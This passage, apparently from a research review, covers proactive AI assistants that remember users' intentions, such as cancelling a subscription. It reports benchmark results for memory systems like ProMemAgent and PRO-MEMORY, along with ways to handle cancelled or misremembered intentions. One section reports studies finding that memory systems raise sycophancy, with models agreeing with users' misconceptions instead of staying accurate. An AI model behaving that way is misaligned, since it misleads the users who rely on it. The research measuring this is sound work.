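| No opportunity | She still wants to cancel but is driving | Stay silent |
| Already resolved | She decided on Thursday to keep it | Stay silent |
| Never formed | She opened the account page only to change her password | Stay silent |

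ProMemAgent, which Xu and colleagues built for this, stores facts from each event, along with cues describing future situations where those facts might matter. For an empty milk carton, it could store the cue "in a grocery store". If a later event updates a fact, such as someone bringing milk home, it links the old fact to that event. It compares the present situation with both the stored cues and past events, then follows the links. It passes ten past events to a model that decides whether to speak.

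The main score is F1, which counts missed intentions and needless interventions equally:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of intentions the assistant correctly acts on, FP is the number of times it intervenes wrongly, and FN is the number of intentions it misses. The false detection rate is the share of timelines needing no intervention in which the assistant intervenes.

| | GPT-5.4 with the full history | ProMemAgent | ProMemAgent without links |
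|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 65.5 | 75.2 | 65.9 |
| Due intentions acted on | 77.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| False detections | 24.0% | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Resolved intentions for which it found both the start and the resolution | | 72% | 38% |

GPT-5.4 detected more of the due intentions, but it also interrupted needlessly more than five times as often. This comparison gives ProMemAgent an advantage, because Xu and colleagues trained its small model on other scenarios from the same benchmark, while GPT-5.4 had no such training. Comparing the system with and without links is fairer, because nothing else changed. Removing the links didn't make the system miss any more due intentions, but it more than tripled the false detections, so an assistant needs to remember how a matter ended as well as how it began.

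The assistant should stay silent in three quarters of the benchmark's timelines, but in daily life that share would be much higher. If a reminder were needed at one moment in a hundred, these rates would mean that only about 14% of ProMemAgent's interventions were warranted, and 3% of GPT-5.4's.

The benchmark also shows that ordinary search suits this task poorly. When Xu and colleagues limited ProMemAgent to comparing the current event with past ones, it found the start of only 26% of due intentions, although the same search found the relevant event for 99.5% of direct questions about the past. People's memory for intentions can fail in the same way.

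### A record for each intention

Another approach is to keep a separate record of each intention. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO-MEMORY, a system whose records contain the goal, any condition for acting on it, whether it should happen once or repeatedly, and references to the supporting evidence. For the subscription, the goal would be to cancel, with no condition, and the evidence would be Monday's clicks.

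When something new happens, PRO-MEMORY goes through these steps:

1. It creates a record for any new intention, or adds the new evidence to an existing record without rewriting the goal.
2. It selects up to eight intentions that the event might affect and rereads the evidence for each.
3. It decides whether to act, wait or look up a missing fact, or whether the intention is satisfied or withdrawn (Bei and colleagues call the last state "invalidated").
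4. It updates the record according to what the assistant actually did, since it may not carry out everything it considered.

The difference between satisfied and withdrawn matters most for repeated tasks. Paying this month's rent satisfies the intention until rent is due again next month, whereas moving out withdraws it permanently. The message that the Monday user sends on Thursday would also mark her intention as withdrawn, and PRO-MEMORY would stop considering it.

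Bei and colleagues tested the system on *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), a benchmark adapted from a board game psychologists use to study prospective memory. A model goes through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing everyday activities, and must remember to carry out 81 tasks at the right time. Liu and Gabriel tried eight models in eight setups. The best setup, which let the model turn on regular prompts to check for new information, averaged an F1 of 65.1%. A running to-do list came second at 62.8% and led to the fewest wrong actions. In every setup, the models completed fewer than half of the tasks whose details changed during the week.

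| Method on PM-Bench | Average F1 over five models |
|---|---|
| PRO-MEMORY | 73.2% |
| Best other memory system | 69.5% |
| No memory system | 47.9% |

Part of PRO-MEMORY's advantage came from feedback on its errors, which it received after each simulated day with two of the five models. The other systems received no such feedback. In repeated tests on three models, PRO-MEMORY's average lead over the best alternative was 3.9 percentage points with the feedback and 1.9 without it.

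The evidence for the withdrawn state is thin. PM-Bench's week includes only two cancellations, and Bei and colleagues didn't test a version without that state. In one case they describe, a user planned to call an insurance desk, then cancelled. PRO-MEMORY stayed silent at the scheduled time, while another memory system proposed the call. Bei and colleagues tested the links to evidence more directly. Replacing those links with the most recent evidence lowered F1 by 8.5 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than doubled false alarms.

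PRO-MEMORY retires a one-time intention as soon as the assistant acts on it, which prevents repeated reminders. This rule would work badly for the subscription if the action was a reminder that the user never saw, because the assistant would drop the intention while she still wanted to cancel. For reminders, the record needs another state, such as "reminded, no response yet".

### Tests that leave out the user's memory

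In *MemoProAgent*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on first-person video and a year of simulated memories, only about 0.2% of which were relevant to the reminder. An assistant succeeded only if it spoke exactly once, at the right time, and gave a suitable reminder. GPT-5.3-Chat did this 96% of the time when it received the right memory at the right moment. Its success rate fell to 38% when it had to choose the moment itself, and to 15% when it had to find the memory. Their own system, also called MemoProAgent, filters out memories that are accurate but not worth an interruption, and it succeeded 42% of the time after training.

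All these benchmarks test what the assistant remembers, but none models what the user remembers. In CPMBench, the right response depends on whether the intention is open and the person can act on it, so an assistant gets credit for mentioning oat milk to a shopper even when she is already walking towards it. PM-Bench puts the model in the place of the person who has to remember. Zhu and colleagues trained a maze assistant that did estimate what its user remembered, but it was given her goal.

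Researchers could combine the two by adding a CPMBench variant in which the intention is open but the person clearly has it in mind, for example because she has just put milk on her shopping list. The right response would be to say nothing. An assistant could fail by forgetting that she needs milk or by assuming that she has forgotten it.

### When people contradict themselves

On Monday the user began cancelling the service, and on Thursday she said she would keep it. The usual way to handle such contradictions is to believe the latest statement. PM-Bench, for example, instructs models to "Always follow the most recent instruction for any task." This is sensible for wishes, since people are entitled to change their minds.

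It works less well for statements about the past. Suppose she says two weeks later, "I already cancelled that." She still wants the subscription cancelled, but she is wrong that she cancelled it, and an assistant that believes her will let her go on paying. It should check the account and tell her that the subscription is still running.

Sometimes the assistant can't check what happened and has to decide whether to trust its own memory or the user's. Suppose a user says she cancelled something, but the assistant has no record of it, and people who make this claim are right 90% of the time. If the assistant's records miss 5% of real cancellations, the probability that she is right falls to 31%. If they miss 40%, perhaps because she often uses her phone, it falls only to 78%. The assistant therefore needs a memory bound for itself as well as one for the user.

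The closest published tests involve false beliefs about the world rather than people's false memories of what they did or wanted. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which users express misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. They measured *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users rather than be accurate. All three memory systems they tested increased sycophancy, with rates up to 40% higher than when the model had the conversation itself in its context. This seems to be mainly because the systems saved snippets of what users had said and left out the corrections.

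*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a similar effect from placing a mistaken user memory before a factual question. In the model with the largest increase, the sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

The same error could occur in the subscription example. If the user says the service comes free with her phone plan, and the assistant explains that it doesn't, a memory system might save only her claim. Weeks later, the assistant could tell her there is nothing to cancel.

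Researchers could test how assistants treat false recollections by giving them pairs of histories that end with the same words, such as "I never wanted to cancel that." In one history, the user opened the cancellation page by accident. In the other, she wrote that she wanted to cancel before the next payment. The assistant should respect her present wish in both cases. In the second, it could also mention what she wrote, in case she has forgotten why she wanted to cancel.

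Systems that learn from behaviour face this problem without any statement to check. The robot in Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, revises its record of a person's routine at the end of each day. When the routine changed in an experiment, the robot adapted after one revision. But a system that learns this quickly could mistake one forgotten step for a new habit.

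### What the assistant should write down

The assistant should record where each item in its memory came from and when. "Opened the cancellation page on Monday, chose a reason, did not confirm" is a better record than "wants to cancel", which is the assistant's conclusion. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) warns that a summary restates an agent's situation in a new voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

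Without provenance, an assistant may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose Monday's clicks raised its estimate that she wanted to cancel from 0.5 to 0.7. If it later reads its own note that she "wants to cancel" and treats the note as independent evidence of the same strength, the estimate rises to 0.84, although she has done nothing new. PRO-MEMORY guards against a related error by not letting an observation serve as both the historical evidence for an intention and the current reason to act on it.

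An assistant needs to preserve cancelled intentions as carefully as active ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 requirements that users gave in 44 real coding sessions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what the agent should leave alone. The paper's explanation is that an agent can recover the first kind from its unfinished work, while nothing in the work shows what it was supposed to avoid. A decision to keep a subscription is similarly hard to recover, because the account looks exactly as it did before the user decided.

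Storing such decisions outside the summary helps. When Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract standing instructions and attach them to the compacted history, over 90% of the instructions survived in all three kinds of history, compared with the earlier average of 17%. For a cancelled intention, the separate entry should contain the user's words, their date and what "it" referred to. The assistant should keep the entry after closing the matter. If it deletes the intention and the cancellation together, it may later find Monday's clicks in an old log and resume the cancelled task.

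Finally, the assistant should treat gaps in its records as missing data, since the absence of a message is informative only if the assistant would still have the message. Suppose half of the users who decide to keep the service would say so, and none of those who want to cancel would. The assistant finds no such message from the Monday user. If r is the chance that it would have kept one, the probability that she wants to cancel is

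0.61 / (0.61 + 0.39 × (1 − 0.5r))

| Chance that it would have kept the message | Probability that she wants to cancel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.61 |

With the earlier values for asking and reminding, an assistant with perfect records would offer to cancel for her, while the others would only remind her.

Gaps in the interaction trace need the same treatment. If the assistant was offline all week, it has no evidence about whether she went back to the cancellation page, so its estimate should stay at Monday's 0.7. If it instead treated the gap as a week without a visit and assumed she had a perfect memory, it would lower the estimate to 0.20.

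To make these corrections, the assistant has to know that something is missing. *Wait...what was I doing?* points out that an agent has little reason to look for what a summary removed if it doesn't know what that was. The coding agent Pi starts every compacted history with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. In the subscription example, a more useful notice would say that the summary covers Monday to Friday and may omit changes of mind, and would say where to find the original messages.
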